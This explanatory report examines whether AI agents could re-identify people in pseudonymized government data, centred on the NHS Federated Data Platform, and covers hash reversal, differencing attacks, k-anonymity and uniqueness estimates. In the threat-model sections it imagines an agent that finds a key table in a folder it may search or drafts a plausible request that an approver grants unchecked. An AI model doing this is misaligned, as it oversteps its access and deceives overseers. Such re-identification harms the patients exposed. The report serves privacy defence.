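# Can AI agents re-identify people in pseudonymized government data?

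## Linked government data and the gate that hides names

A linked dataset, or fused dataset, joins records about the same people from several agencies. A single row might combine a person's hospital stay, tax bill, benefit claim and immigration status. Because such a row reveals far more than any of its parts, the custodian (the body that holds the data) usually pseudonymizes the records. This means replacing names and official numbers with codes before analysts see the records, while keeping a way to turn the codes back into names. A pseudonymization gate is the set of controls that masks the records and restores a name only when someone with authority approves.

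Until recently, the users of masked records were human analysts. Now a user may be an AI agent, a language model that plans its own steps and uses tools such as web search, code and database queries. Whether the codes still hide people's identities from an agent depends on what the masked records contain, what else the agent can access, and how the custodian protects the means of linking codes back to names.

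### Why governments join records

Agencies collect data for separate purposes, but many useful questions need data from several agencies. A health service that wants to know why one district has so many emergency admissions may need housing and income data as well as hospital data. NHS England's *How we are protecting privacy and confidentiality* justifies linkage on the grounds that a single health problem can have social, environmental and economic causes, and that local planners link data to predict what care people will need. Researchers are also interested in NHS data because they include the medical histories of a large and diverse population going back decades (House of Lords Library, 2026). Another motive is administrative. NHS England runs more than 400 national data collections and, according to its *FDP Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2025), was gathering them through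 over 25 separate mechanisms. Elsewhere the aim may be to catch fraud, as in the United States, where the federal government has pushed since 2025 to pool records across agencies.

England's NHS Federated Data Platform is a useful case to study because NHS England publishes privacy assessments for many of its parts. A consortium led by Palantir, a US data-analysis company, won the £330 million contract in 2023. *Palantir and the NHS*, by the campaign group EveryDoctor, reports that a health minister told MPs in November 2026 that the government would extend the contract to March 2029. In the Health and Social Care Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist at Oxford, described the platform as an overlay: a user asks a question that involves several kinds of data and gets one combined response, without seeing the separate data stores underneath.

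The platform has no single central database. *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* (Powell, 2026) explains that each participating hospital trust and integrated care board (a regional body that plans and buys care) has its own version, or "instance", and that NHS England runs a national one. The platform also holds a narrower range of data than a dataset that combines health, tax and immigration records. NHS England's *Frequently asked questions (FAQs)* states that no product on the platform holds immigration or residency status. The masking problem is the same, though, and a health record alone contains many details that could help an attacker identify someone.

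### Pseudonymized is not anonymous

Officials often use "de-identified" for both pseudonymized and anonymized data, which blurs a legally important distinction. NHS England's governance rules, *Federated Data Platform*, adopt the UK definition of pseudonymization, which is processing personal data so that nobody can attribute it to a specific individual without additional information. The holder must protect that information, typically a key or a look-up table, and keep it separately. Because it exists, the masked records remain personal data, and data protection law still applies to them.

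Anonymization under the same rules is stricter, because the recipient must be unable to identify anyone, even indirectly, by any of the "means reasonably likely to be used". Data protection law no longer covers data that meet this standard.

The phrase about means makes anonymity depend on the recipient as well as the table. A file may be anonymous to a planner with a spreadsheet, but if the same planner gets an agent that can search the web for every row, the file may stop being anonymous even though its data hasn't changed.

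### How a record reaches an analyst

In the design that NHS England assessed in July 2025, a hospital sends a record, such as a cancer referral that a national planner will use, to the National Data Integration Tenant (NDIT), the platform's intake area. Hospitals can see only their own uploads. The record then moves, still in identifiable form, to an internal area where software checks it for errors and matches it against a patient index to establish whose record it is. The index, which NHS England derives from the national demographic register, also includes history such as previous addresses.

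From there the record passes through NHS-PET (NHS Privacy Enhancing Technology) and comes out under a pseudonym. NHS England expects most analysis and linkage to happen after this point. The intake area still holds only "a small number" of datasets, according to NHS England's *Response to the National Data Guardian’s request for clarification*. NHS England's *NHS Federated Data Platform data protection impact assessment* (2026) states that it is under review, so the design may change.

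NHS England's *NHS Federated Data Platform privacy notice* describes two functions of NHS-PET. It registers data flows by recording what types of data each instance uses and for what purpose, without processing the personal data. It also "treats" data by removing or replacing identifiers. A separate supplier, the health-data company IQVIA, provides NHS-PET under a contract that Contracts Finder (2024) values at about £28 million. In a written answer to Parliament, the health minister Karin Smyth gave independence as the reason for using a separate supplier (Smyth (2025), in *NHS*). The separation also has a practical benefit. When a task needs only masked data, IQVIA's software can remove the identifiers before the data enter the instance that Palantir's software runs.

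Analysts can still link records after masking because NHS-PET replaces identifiers consistently. If a patient's NHS number becomes the code 7QX in the hospital data, it also becomes 7QX in the waiting-list data, so an analyst can join the two tables on the code without learning the number. NHS England's *Overarching data protection impact assessment (DPIA) for the Federated Data Platform (FDP)* describes this kind of linkage by "common pseudonyms". However, every dataset that shares the code adds columns to the same patient's row, and anyone who identifies the patient learns what is in all of them.

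NHS-PET is now treating patient data, although older documents suggest otherwise. In 2024 NHS England said that NHS-PET would not process patient data while existing users moved to the new platform, and the overarching assessment still describes de-identification as a future step. NHS England's *National Data Integration Tenant (NDIT) Federated Data Platform (FDP) product privacy notice*, updated in January 2026, names IQVIA as the processor that treats the data. Horsfall (2026), writing for IQVIA in *NHS-PET*, reports that the system treated more than 2.5 trillion data fields in the year to March 2026. This is a supplier's count of fields, so it is good evidence of heavy use but no evidence of how well the pseudonyms resist attack. The technical impact assessment of NHS-PET would be more relevant. It is one of three updated assessments that NHS England expected to publish in December 2025,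 according to Merron (2025) in *Medical Records*, another ministerial answer.

NHS England's accounts are also inconsistent about what data is behind the gate. Its FAQ describes the regional and national instances as holding only aggregate statistics. But according to the intake assessment, analysts work on pseudonymized data in the national instance, and the revision history of a separate assessment (NHS England, 2025) lists "pseudonymised pathway data" among the additions to the platform's data model. The assessments are more specific and probably more reliable. The difference matters a lot when judging the gate, because some attacks work on individual rows but not on aggregate statistics.

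### What a masked record still gives away

The table below is invented. It covers everyone of working age in two small districts, and the custodian has removed names, street addresses and official numbers.

| Code | Birth year | District | Occupation | Diagnosis (from hospital) | Benefit (from benefits office) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7QX | 1961 | Northmoor | Vet | Epilepsy | None |
| 2LB | 1988 | Northmoor | Teacher | Diabetes | Housing support |
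| 9RD | 1988 | Northmoor | Teacher | Diabetes | None |
| 4KT | 1975 | Eastholt | Driver | Asthma | Disability benefit |

The custodian removed direct identifiers, which each identify a person on their own, as a social security number does. Birth year, district and occupation are quasi-identifiers, which don't identify anyone on their own but may match only one person when combined.

Suppose a veterinary practice's website lists the only vet in Northmoor, with a photograph and the year she qualified. The website is auxiliary data, outside information that an attacker can compare with masked records. It fits only row 7QX, so the attacker can re-identify her by putting her name to the row, and now knows about the epilepsy. The inference is reliable only because the table covers everyone in the district. If the table were a sample, the row might belong to a second vet whom the website does not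 mention.

Suppose somebody knows that a neighbor teaches in Northmoor and was born in 1988. Two rows fit, and nothing in the hospital data distinguishes them. But both rows list diabetes, so somebody who can't tell which row is hers can still infer that she has diabetes. This is called attribute disclosure, which means learning something about a known person without necessarily finding that person's record. A custodian who checks only whether each row matches another will miss it.

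The last column shows what linkage adds. With the hospital data alone, the attacker could not tell the two teachers apart. If the attacker also knows that the neighbor receives housing support, they can identify row 2LB as hers.

Real tables have many more columns than this one. The intake area may process marital status, ethnic origin, religion and physical description along with diagnoses and treatment. NHS England says in its notice that it removes identifiers including name, NHS number, "full address and full date of birth". The word "full" would allow an age or a broad area to remain, and planners could hardly work without them.

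### What an AI agent adds to a database user

A patient person with a search engine could carry out every step above. An agent mostly saves labor. Finding the Northmoor vet might take a person ten minutes, which is practical for one target but not for fifty thousand rows. An agent can pick out the unusual details in each row, search for them, write code to compare what it finds with the table, drop the poor matches and try again.

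Older matching methods worked best when the attacker had a second table with similar columns, such as an electoral register. A language model can also use ordinary prose as auxiliary data, for example by extracting "vet", "Northmoor" and "about sixty" from a local newspaper story. An agent can keep track of a long series of query results and notice when two differ by one person, which is easy to automate but tedious to do by hand.

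None of this requires extra permissions. The NHS platform limits which data a user may open by role (what a person's job requires) and by purpose (what the data are for). These rules do not govern what the user can then infer from the data. NHS England describes the platform as a foundation for future innovation "including AI tools", so this scenario is plausible.

### Three attackers

**An outsider with a leaked or shared extract** has a copy of masked rows but no access to the system they came from. Data can leave the NHS platform with the controlling organization's approval, and approved users can connect outside tools such as Excel, Tableau and Power BI. NHS England lists leakage among the platform's risks. Once a file is out, the platform's audit log no longer records what anyone does with it, and the outsider can work on it indefinitely as more auxiliary data appear online. However,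 she has no approver she could ask for another column. A researcher who receives an extract lawfully holds the same file but is bound by a contract, which may or may not be enough to prevent re-identification.

**An insider who can only query** types questions and gets back counts, averages or charts, never the rows themselves, and the system can log each question. He can ask repeatedly, and he often knows something about the target, who may be a colleague or a former partner. NHS England considers a related insider with more access, an internal "bad actor" who deliberately uses confidential data in the intake area to identify people. It rates the likelihood of harm as remote, the severity as significant and the remaining risk as low. Its reasons include the small number of staff with access, their training, their employment contracts, and the fact that knowingly re-identifying someone is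 a criminal offense. Apart from the limit on staff numbers, these measures rely on a person's sense of duty and fear of being caught.

An authorized agent can re-identify people by linking records during ordinary work, without anyone intending an attack. For example, a planner might ask an agent why some patients miss follow-up appointments. The agent could join three tables, find a cluster of missed visits after a road accident, search the news for context, and write a summary that makes the one surviving driver easy to recognize. An agent removing duplicates might also go online to check whether two codes belong to the same person. In both cases, the agent has valid access and an approved purpose, and its queries look routine in the log. Training and employment contracts bind the planner but not the agent. UK law also covers reckless re-identification, which might apply to whoever set the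 task, but only after someone has been identified.

### Three ways to defeat the gate

*Matching masked records to outside data* is the method used against the Northmoor vet, and it is usually the only one available to an outsider with an extract. The attacker needs rows, quasi-identifiers and a named source to compare them with. She doesn't need the key, so stronger encryption of the pseudonyms doesn't stop her. The custodian can remove columns or make them coarser, for example by replacing a birth year with a decade, but analysts lose the same detail that the attacker does.

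*Combining permitted answers* can expose someone even when nobody can see individual records. Suppose a query tool reports only totals. One query shows that 37 people in Northmoor have epilepsy, and another shows that 36 people there have epilepsy and are not vets. Each total covers dozens of people, so neither identifies anyone alone. But Northmoor has only one vet, so the difference reveals that the vet has epilepsy. This is a differencing attack, and an insider who can only run queries can use it. With enough published totals, an attacker can also rebuild the underlying records in a reconstruction attack.

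NHS England's governance rules define aggregated data as counts presented so that they "cannot directly or indirectly identify an individual". Either of the two totals might meet that definition alone, but together they do not. A custodian therefore has to consider what answers reveal in combination, either by checking each query against earlier ones or by using differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one person's data can change what is released.

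*Obtaining the means to restore names* lets an agent identify people without inferring who they are. The means may be an encryption key, a look-up table, the store of identifiable data, or approval from someone who can unlock any of these. A custodian cannot simply destroy them all, because restoring names has legitimate uses. For example, if an analysis finds patients overdue for a scan, someone must be able to contact them. Horsfall lists "controlled re-identification" for direct care, where the rules permit it, among the functions of NHS-PET.

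Each of these routes needs its own safeguard. NHS England acknowledges a risk that staff cleared for masked data in the intake area will be given access to the identifiable data there by mistake, so it puts the two groups of users in separate "organizations" within the software. In July 2025, as an interim measure, a single senior official approved every request for access to the area. Stan (2026), in *NHS England admits it hid Palantir’s access to patient data*, reported that NHS England has admitted its paperwork failed to disclose that staff at Palantir, a supplier, had access to identifiable patient data. An agent with wide permissions might reach the names through any of these routes, perhaps by finding a look-up table in a folder it was allowed to search, or by drafting a plausible request that a busy approver grants without checking it closely.

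## Replacing names with pseudonyms

The gate first has to replace a value such as a social security number with a consistent code that nobody outside the gate can reverse. Custodians mostly choose among a plain hash, a keyed hash, a random token and encryption.

### Why a plain hash fails

A hash function is a formula that turns any input into a scrambled value of fixed length. The same input always gives the same output, so analysts can join tables on a hashed number. Nobody can run the formula backwards, so hashing seems to hide identities without requiring a key to guard or a table of pseudonyms to store.

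But anyone can run the formula forwards. A nine-digit number has at most a billion possible values, so an attacker can hash all of them, store each result beside its input, and look up every code in the masked file. An NHS number is no safer, because the last of its ten digits is a check digit calculated from the other nine.

Computing a billion hashes takes little time or storage. In 2014 the software engineer Vijay Pandurangan computed about 22 million in under two minutes, and at that rate a billion would take about an hour and a half. At 20 bytes per entry, the list would fill about 20 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. The same list would also work on every other file masked with the same function.

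Pandurangan was examining logs of more than 173 million New York taxi trips, which the city's taxi regulator had released in response to a freedom of information request. The logs included the time and place of each pickup and drop-off. The regulator had hashed each driver's license number and each taxi's number with MD5, an old hash function. Someone online noticed that one driver seemed to do an implausible amount of business. Pandurangan recognized that driver's code as the MD5 hash of "0", so the busy driver was a data error. He could also tell from the match that the regulator had added nothing secret to the numbers before hashing them.

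The format of the numbers allowed only about 3 million license numbers and 19 million taxi numbers, so Pandurangan was able to unmask the whole file within an hour using about ten computers. Public records connect license numbers to drivers' names, so anyone could then have calculated a named driver's gross income or guessed where he lived.

The security writer Bruce Schneier (2014), in *Risks of Not Understanding a One-Way Function*, blamed the lack of a salt, a random string that the software adds to each input before hashing, but a salt protects the codes only if it is secret. If one salt serves the whole file and the attacker knows it, she can add it to each of her billion candidates and hash them again. If every row has its own salt, she needs a new list for each row, but analysts can't join tables because the same person has a different code in each. The UK data protection regulator's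 guidance, the ICO's *Pseudonymisation*, distinguishes a salt from a "pepper", which the custodian never shares and stores apart from the hashes.

Another partial remedy is a deliberately slow hash function such as bcrypt. If each hash takes a tenth of a second, one processor would need just over three years to hash a billion numbers, but a thousand rented processors would need about 28 hours. That might deter a curious employee, but probably not a foreign intelligence service.

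### Keyed hashes, tokens and encryption

A keyed hash computes the code from both the number and a secret key. An attacker who has the file but not the key would have to guess the key to build her list. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible values, so trying them all at a billion guesses a second would take roughly 10<sup>22</sup> years. *Deploying Pseudonymisation Techniques* (2022), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, rates plain hashes as weak and keyed hashes as robust.

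The protection fails if the attacker can use the masking service. An earlier ENISA report, *Pseudonymisation Techniques and Best Practices* (2019), calls this "black box" access. Without seeing the key, an attacker can submit all billion possible numbers and read back their codes, or submit only the number she cares about. An AI agent could get this access if a developer includes the masking service among its tools. The service should therefore run outside the environment where analysts and their agents work, and it should limit how many numbers any caller can submit.

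A keyed hash is also one-way only for people without the key. The custodian, or a thief who copies the key, can use it to hash a billion numbers and match the results to the codes.

A random token has no mathematical connection to the number it replaces. The system draws a random code for each person and records the pair in a lookup table, so an outsider would need the table to turn a token back into a number. The system has to maintain this table, which grows with every new person, and use it whenever new data arrive. Tokens can also repeat by chance. If a system drew ten-digit tokens for 60 million people without checking for duplicates, about 180,000 pairs of people would share one, and their medical histories would merge. Longer tokens or a simple check prevent this. Numbering people 1, 2, 3 and so on also avoids repeats, but the codes then reveal the order in which people entered the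 dataset.

Encryption scrambles the number with a key, and anyone with the key can unscramble it in one step. A health service that sometimes has to contact the patient behind a code can do so without keeping a table that matches codes to numbers, but a thief who gets the key can unscramble the codes just as easily. The encryption must be deterministic, meaning that the same number always gives the same code, or analysts can't use the codes to join tables.

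Pandurangan thought that either random numbers or encryption would have protected the taxi and license numbers. For a linked dataset, any of the three methods that rely on a secret will make the pseudonyms hard to reverse for an outsider who has an extract. The choice among them depends mainly on how often someone must restore a name and who can be trusted with the key or table.

### One code everywhere, or one for each project

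When datasets share pseudonyms, as they do on the NHS platform, anyone who obtains two extracts can link their records, even if the extracts were released for unrelated reasons.

*HSCIC Data Pseudonymisation Review* (Roebuck, 2014), an interim report for the body that then held England's central health data, recommended new pseudonyms "per customer, per purpose" each time data left the organization. A custodian can do this by keeping a separate key for each project. The Northmoor vet might be 7QX in a cancer study and M4T in a housing study. Two research teams that pooled their files, or an agent with access to both, could not use the codes to link the files.

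Someone with both extracts might still join them on the other columns they share. If both give birth year, district and occupation, the vet's two rows match without a shared code. Project-specific codes work well only when the extracts have few columns in common.

This protection slows analysts down, because when a legitimate question needs both files, the custodian has to join them and issue a third set of codes. The delay is useful, though, because it forces someone to ask whether the project needs the combined data. A custodian can go further and issue a new code each time a person appears, which ENISA's 2019 report describes as the best protection. But then a planner looking at ten hospital admissions could not tell whether they were ten patients or one patient admitted ten times. For most government work, one code per person within a project is a better compromise.

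### Blurring the other columns

Roebuck's minimum standard requires the custodian to encrypt, remove or blur every field that could identify a person or small group, including postcode and date of birth as well as the official number. Blurring, or coarsening, makes more people share each value. In a town of 36,500 people whose ages are spread evenly over a century, on average one resident was born on any given date, 365 in any given year, and 3,650 in any given decade.

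What the analyst loses depends on the column.

| Exact value | Coarser value | Question that becomes hard to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | Year of birth | Do babies get their first vaccines on time? |
| Date of admission | Month of admission | How many patients return within a week? |
| Full postcode | District | Is asthma more common beside busy roads? |
| Vet | Health professional | Do vets catch more infections from animals? |

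The custodian can alter dates less drastically by shifting all of one patient's dates by the same random number of days. This preserves intervals, such as the time between an operation and a readmission, but the analyst loses the season, the day of the week and any link to outside events such as a heatwave. An attacker loses this information too, and can no longer match an admission to a news report by its date.

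Rare values need separate attention because a column can be coarse for almost everyone and still expose one person. The ICO suggests removing outliers and rare characteristics that could reveal someone without the key. This may remove most of the patients from a study of a rare disease, though it would barely affect a study of diabetes. Roebuck also suggests releasing a sample instead of the whole dataset, so that an attacker can't be sure her target is in it, but a sample is little use to an official who has to find every overdue patient.

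Roebuck acknowledged that this minimum leaves many quasi-identifiers in the data, including treatment types, dates of contact with the health service and broad demographic details, and that much research depends on them.

Specialists disagree about whether detailed records can be de-identified and still be useful. *Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off* (2019) argues that de-identifying detailed individual records doesn't work unless the changes are large enough to remove much of the data's value. *How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization* (2018), from the Universitat Rovira i Virgili in Spain, blames well-known failures on poor work that ignored about 40 years of research, including studies of coarsening. It also points out that finding a unique record doesn't by itself reveal whose record it is.

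The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because both consider a file unsafe if only its direct identifiers have been removed. They differ over how useful the data are after proper treatment, which depends on the question being studied. Researchers can still count diabetes cases by region when ages are grouped into ten-year bands, but they can't study side effects in the days after a dose if dates give only the month.

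### Names inside free text

In a table, names are in a known column, but in a discharge letter or a benefit officer's notes, they can appear anywhere, possibly misspelled or as part of a hospital's name. The software has to find each identifier before replacing it. It can miss a name or remove something harmless, such as a drug that sounds like a surname.

A removal rate alone therefore proves little. *Morpheus* (2026), which tests a masking system for Greek clinical text, notes that a program could score 100% by deleting the whole document. It also checked clinical details that should stay unchanged, and found that the system altered 2.8% of them.

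*The Text Beside the Image* (Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the best results so far. Its main test used 400 German cardiology discharge letters from which the real names had already been removed. The researchers inserted invented names, which also gave them an answer key. They ran 15 detectors, including a set of rules and eight large language models, and recommended combining 13 of them. If any of the 13 flagged a word as an identifier, the system replaced it. It replaced people's names with other realistic names, using a keyed hash to keep the replacements consistent across the letters.

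The system missed one of 2,800 mentions of people. It also altered about 13% of the text that it should have left alone. At least one name or other identifier that the system was meant to replace remained in 9.5% of letters.

The researchers then attacked the masked text. They first compared the frequency of each replacement name with a public list of common names, hoping to match frequent replacements to frequent real names, but identified nobody. Next they tried to recognize the same person in different documents from the words around the name. On the discharge letters, even a trained attack ranked the right person first in about one of 138 attempts, which is consistent with guessing.

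However, the letters are a weak test of linking. Even before masking, the attack succeeded at most 2.73% of the time. Most patients appear in only one letter, and discharge letters use similar wording for everyone. Maier and colleagues write that the near-zero figures "describe the corpus more than the protection". They also left dates in the text, which they acknowledge can help an attacker identify people.

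A collection of 58,636 emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company, is a better test because the same people recur in it naturally. The untrained attack ranked the right person first for 72% of queries on the original emails and 0.93% after masking. Training raised the success rate on masked emails to 3.94%, still low but far above the one in 3,697 expected by chance. When the researchers required two detectors to agree before replacing a word, the number of names left unmasked rose from 152 to 1,816, and the untrained attack's success rate rose to about 5%.

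These results support the conclusion of Maier's post *The Text Beside the Image* (October 2026) that, with enough detectors, pseudonymizing clinical free text "has become very safe". He advises spending money on finding every identifier rather than on cleverer replacements.

Another result complicates this advice. The researchers gave a language model ten candidate names for a masked passage and asked it to pick the right one, so guessing would succeed 10% of the time. On public court judgments, the model chose correctly 11% of the time when the text contained false names and 34% of the time when it contained blank placeholders. The researchers think the model had memorized the cases during training and that the false names led to wrong answers. An attacker who suspects that the names are false can replace them with blanks. On the German letters, which are not freely available online, the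 model did no better than chance with either kind of replacement.

*A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) is less reassuring. It assumes that the attacker already knows something about the target. For each record, the researchers picked three facts at random and reworded them, as if a friend had mentioned them. A search model then looked for the masked record closest in meaning to those facts. They tested this on patient descriptions from US medical licensing exams and on summaries of real people's conversations with ChatGPT.

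Without masking, the attack found the correct record for 92% of the medical notes and 97% of the chats. After a commercial tool from Microsoft's Azure service removed personal identifiers, the attack still found 79% and 82%. A stronger method, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the text to hide personal attributes, reduced the rates to 54% and 65%.

The study's best-known figure is that 74% of the information in the medical notes remained available after the Azure tool had processed them. The same measure gives 85% for notes with no masking, so the tool removed little of what the attacker could learn. This is unsurprising, because the tool is designed to remove identifiers rather than medical facts.

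Stronger protection made the notes less useful to a model answering the exam questions. The model scored 69% with the original notes, 67% after the Azure tool masked them, and 62% after the repeated rewriting. Synthetic notes generated with differential privacy revealed much less, but the model scored about 42% with them, slightly below the 44% it scored with no notes.

In some ways, the test is easier for the attacker than a real attack would be. The three facts come from the target's own record, so they are always true and the target is always in the file. Exam cases also contain more distinctive details for their length than many real notes. The attack starts from a person the attacker already knows, so it shows how she could find that person's record, not how she could identify everyone in the file.

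Both studies can be right because they measure different things. Suppose a letter says that Anna Weber, a vet from Northmoor, had a seizure while judging ponies at a county show, and the software changes her name and town. It would score perfectly on the German study's main measure. But a neighbor who saw the seizure still recognizes her and can now read the rest of the letter. The German results are good evidence that software can remove nearly all names from clinical letters, but they provide little evidence about protection against an attacker who knows part of the story, the kind Xin and colleagues tested. Neither study let a model search the web for such facts, though some later experiments with agents do.

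### Signs of a bad mask

A custodian can detect several kinds of weak pseudonyms without running an attack. A staff member can hash her own official number with common functions and look for the result in the file. If it is there, no secret protects the codes. Finding the hash of a zero or a blank shows the same thing, as it did in New York. The ICO advises against the outdated functions MD5 and SHA-1, and against any hash that adds no extra data to the input.

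A pseudonym should not itself contain information about the person. ENISA's 2019 report gives the example of a pseudonym that ends in the person's birth year, which makes it easy to sort people by age but also helps an attacker. In another of its examples, a university gives male students odd-numbered pseudonyms and female students even-numbered ones. If the only two women on a course both scored 100%, anyone who knows this rule and knows that a particular woman took the course can work out her mark.

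Masking a field with few possible values is similarly weak. Replacing twelve birth months with twelve codes hides very little, and the most frequent code in a column of masked first names probably stands for one of the most common names. Other warning signs are the same code appearing in extracts for unrelated projects, a comments field that bypassed the masking software, and a key stored in a folder that analysts and their agents can search.

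A mask can pass all these checks and still fail to hide people. *Anonymizing NYC Taxi Data* (2016) simulated an attack on the New York trips as if the regulator had masked the taxi numbers perfectly. The attacker could still re-identify more than 91% of the taxis, because the file showed where and when they had traveled. Similarly, replacing 7QX with a flawless random token would leave the Northmoor vet's row as recognizable as before.

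## Counting how many masked people are still unique

The Northmoor vet is recognizable because nobody else in the table has the same combination of birth year, district and occupation. Before releasing a masked file, a custodian can count how many other people are unique in the same way.

The standard measure is k-anonymity, which Latanya Sweeney defined in *K-Anonymity* (2002). A release is k-anonymous if each person's row looks the same as the rows of at least k − 1 other people in it. In practice, custodians compare only the quasi-identifiers. The two Northmoor teachers form a group of two, but the vet is unique, meaning in a group of one, so the whole table is only 1-anonymous, which is no protection.

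Group size measures only how hard it is to pick out a person's row, so k-anonymity doesn't hide a person's diagnosis when everyone in their group has the same one, a problem called attribute disclosure.

### Unique in the file or in the population

In *k-map, the weird cousin of k-anonymity*, the privacy blogger Ted imagines a doctor who shares data on about 40 volunteers. One is 79 and lives in Eden, Arizona, in a ZIP code (a US postcode) with about 20 residents. Another is 42 and lives in a Chicago ZIP code with more than 100,000. Each may be unique in the sample, meaning that no other volunteer has the same age and ZIP code. The Eden volunteer is probably also unique in the population, meaning that no one else in the country has that age and ZIP code. A thousand or more people match the Chicago volunteer's age and ZIP code.

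Anyone who is unique in the population is also unique in every sample that includes them, but someone who is unique in a sample may not be unique in the population. El Emam, Buckeridge and colleagues (2011), in *The re-identification risk of Canadians from longitudinal demographics*, explain why this matters to an attacker. If only one woman in the population was born in 1975, and the file has a row for a woman born in 1975, the row must be hers, even if the attacker didn't already know she was in the file. If several such women exist, a single matching row is conclusive only if the attacker already knows that the target is in the file.

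A linked government dataset may cover everyone, and then the two kinds of uniqueness are the same. The custodian can count the unique rows with one query, and so can anyone who obtains a copy. For an extract that covers only some of those people, the custodian needs two counts. Group sizes in the extract show the risk from an attacker who knows that her target is in it. If she doesn't know that, the risk depends on group sizes in the full dataset.

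### A million people and five columns

In a hypothetical region of a million people, the health service holds each person's birth year (80 possible values), sex (2) and district (100). These columns allow 80 × 2 × 100 = 16,000 combinations, or cells, so on average about 62 people share each cell. If people were spread evenly across the cells, almost nobody would be alone in one.

The tax office then adds 50 job groups, which brings the total to 800,000 cells with an average of 1.25 people in each. About 29% of people are alone in their cell. When the benefits office adds five family sizes, the average falls to 0.25 people per cell and about 78% are alone.

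To see where the 29% comes from, take any one resident. Each of the other 999,999 people has a 1 in 800,000 chance of landing in her cell. She is alone if they all miss it, and the chance of that is:

(1 − 1/800,000)<sup>999,999</sup> ≈ e<sup>−1.25</sup> ≈ 0.29

Here e is about 2.718, and 1.25 is the average number of people per cell. The approximation works because 1 − x is almost equal to e<sup>−x</sup> when x is tiny. The same formula gives e<sup>−62.5</sup> for the health file, which is effectively zero, and e<sup>−0.25</sup>, or 0.78, for the file with all five columns. A person can still be alone in a cell when the average is above one, because chance puts four or five people in some cells and nobody in others.

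The number of unique people understates the risk. With 1.25 people per cell, 96% of people are in groups smaller than five, so a custodian who wanted 5-anonymity would have to alter nearly every row. An attacker who knows everyone's details can also guess at random within each group, and she would get one person right per occupied cell on average. Her success rate is the number of occupied cells divided by the number of people, or (1 − e<sup>−λ</sup>)/λ, where λ is the average number of people per cell. She would be right about 57% of the time with four columns and 88% with five.

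### When people are not spread evenly

The formula treats every cell as equally likely, but people cluster in cities and common jobs. The last column below shows the results if half of the cells contain 99% of the people.

| Columns | People per cell | Alone, even spread | Alone, skewed spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year, sex, district | 62.5 | Almost none | 0.3% |
| Plus job group | 1.25 | 29% | 9% |
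| Plus family size | 0.25 | 78% | 61% |

In the two detailed files, skew lowers the number of unique people because most of the population is in crowded cells. In the coarse file, skew raises the number from almost zero to about 2,900, all in the sparse half. A custodian who relied on the average of 62 people per cell would miss these people.

The US census has this kind of skew. About 44% of people are the only one of their sex and age in their census block, the smallest area the census uses, according to *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022). In blocks with fewer than ten residents, the figure is over 95%. Adding race and ethnicity raises the national figure to 57%, according to *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023).

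Columns can also contain overlapping information. Most people born in 1940 have retired, so a job column does little to tell them apart. For both reasons, a custodian who has the linked rows should count the unique ones directly. The formula is more useful when agencies are still deciding whether to link their data.

### What linking does to the count

Each agency's columns multiply the number of cells, so the effect of a new column depends on which columns are already there. If the benefits office had added family size to the health file without the job groups, there would be 12.5 people per cell, and only about four of the million people would be alone in their cell. Adding the same column after the job groups isolates nearly half a million more people. A committee that approves columns one at a time, or reviews each agency's file separately, could easily miss this.

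El Emam and colleagues measured a similar effect in health insurance records for 928,708 people in the Montreal area, about a quarter of its population. From this sample they estimated the share of residents whose history of home postcodes was unique. The share was almost zero with one year of postcodes, 17.4% with two years, 35% with five and about 43% with eleven.

This increase is smaller than simple multiplication would suggest because 48% of residents never moved during the eleven years, and a second copy of the same postcode doesn't distinguish them from their neighbors. The data contained 3,530 postcodes, so two unrelated postcodes per person would give about 12.5 million cells for roughly 3.7 million people. By the formula, about 74% of those people would be alone in their cell.

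A data release that is safe for a single year could become unsafe when several years are linked. In one year's data, few people had a unique combination of sex, month and year of birth, and the first three characters of their postcode. With five years of postcodes, close to 40% did.

### Birth dates and ZIP codes

In the best-known measurement, Sweeney (2000) found that 87% of Americans were likely to have a unique combination of ZIP code, birth date and sex. Her paper, *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, used 1990 census totals for each age group in each ZIP code. The figure was 53% with town or city in place of ZIP code, and 18% with county.

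Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the calculation and found that only 61% of people were unique in 1990 and 63% in 2000. He took census counts by sex and year of age, assumed that birthdays are spread evenly through the year, and calculated how many people would have a unique birth date.

Golle couldn't explain the gap because he lacked details of Sweeney's method, but the counting rule in her paper probably accounts for much of it. She counted everyone in an age group as likely to be unique if there were at least as many possible combinations of birth date and sex as people in the group, and nobody otherwise. Sweeney allows 55,480 combinations over a 76-year lifetime. If 25,000 people in a ZIP code were spread evenly over them, such a rule would count them all as unique, whereas the formula above gives 64%. Golle's 63% is therefore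 the better figure.

His results also show how much coarsening can help when a file has few columns. Replacing the full birth date with the month and year reduced the share of people who were unique from 63% to 4.2%, and giving only the year reduced it to 0.2%.

With many columns, almost everyone is unique. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, estimated that 15 demographic attributes would make 99.98% of people in Massachusetts unique. In the abstract, they extend this figure to all Americans.

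Their model, a Gaussian copula, learns from a sample how common each value is and how strongly the columns are related. It then estimates p, the chance that a randomly chosen person has a given combination of values. In a population of n people, the chance that nobody else has that combination is (1 − p)<sup>n−1</sup>. The worked example uses the same calculation, but here p can differ between combinations.

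Rocher and colleagues tested the model on 210 populations built from census and survey data. When they trained it on 1% of a population, its estimate of the unique share was wrong by about four percentage points on average. Of the people it rated more than 95% likely to be unique, about 7% weren't. The 99.98% figure is therefore good evidence that nearly everyone would be unique, but it isn't precise to two decimal places.

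### Four places and times

Location records contain many more details about each person than a census form does. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) studied 15 months of mobile phone data from 1.5 million people. Each record gave the hour and the nearest antenna. Four such points were enough to single out 95% of people, because no one else's records contained all four.

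Coarsening helped much less than it did with birth dates. Making the data ten times coarser reduces uniqueness by only about a fifth, according to the study's formula. A linked record with dozens of dated hospital visits, benefit payments and border crossings may resemble a phone trace more than a census row, so coarsening one column could do little to reduce uniqueness.

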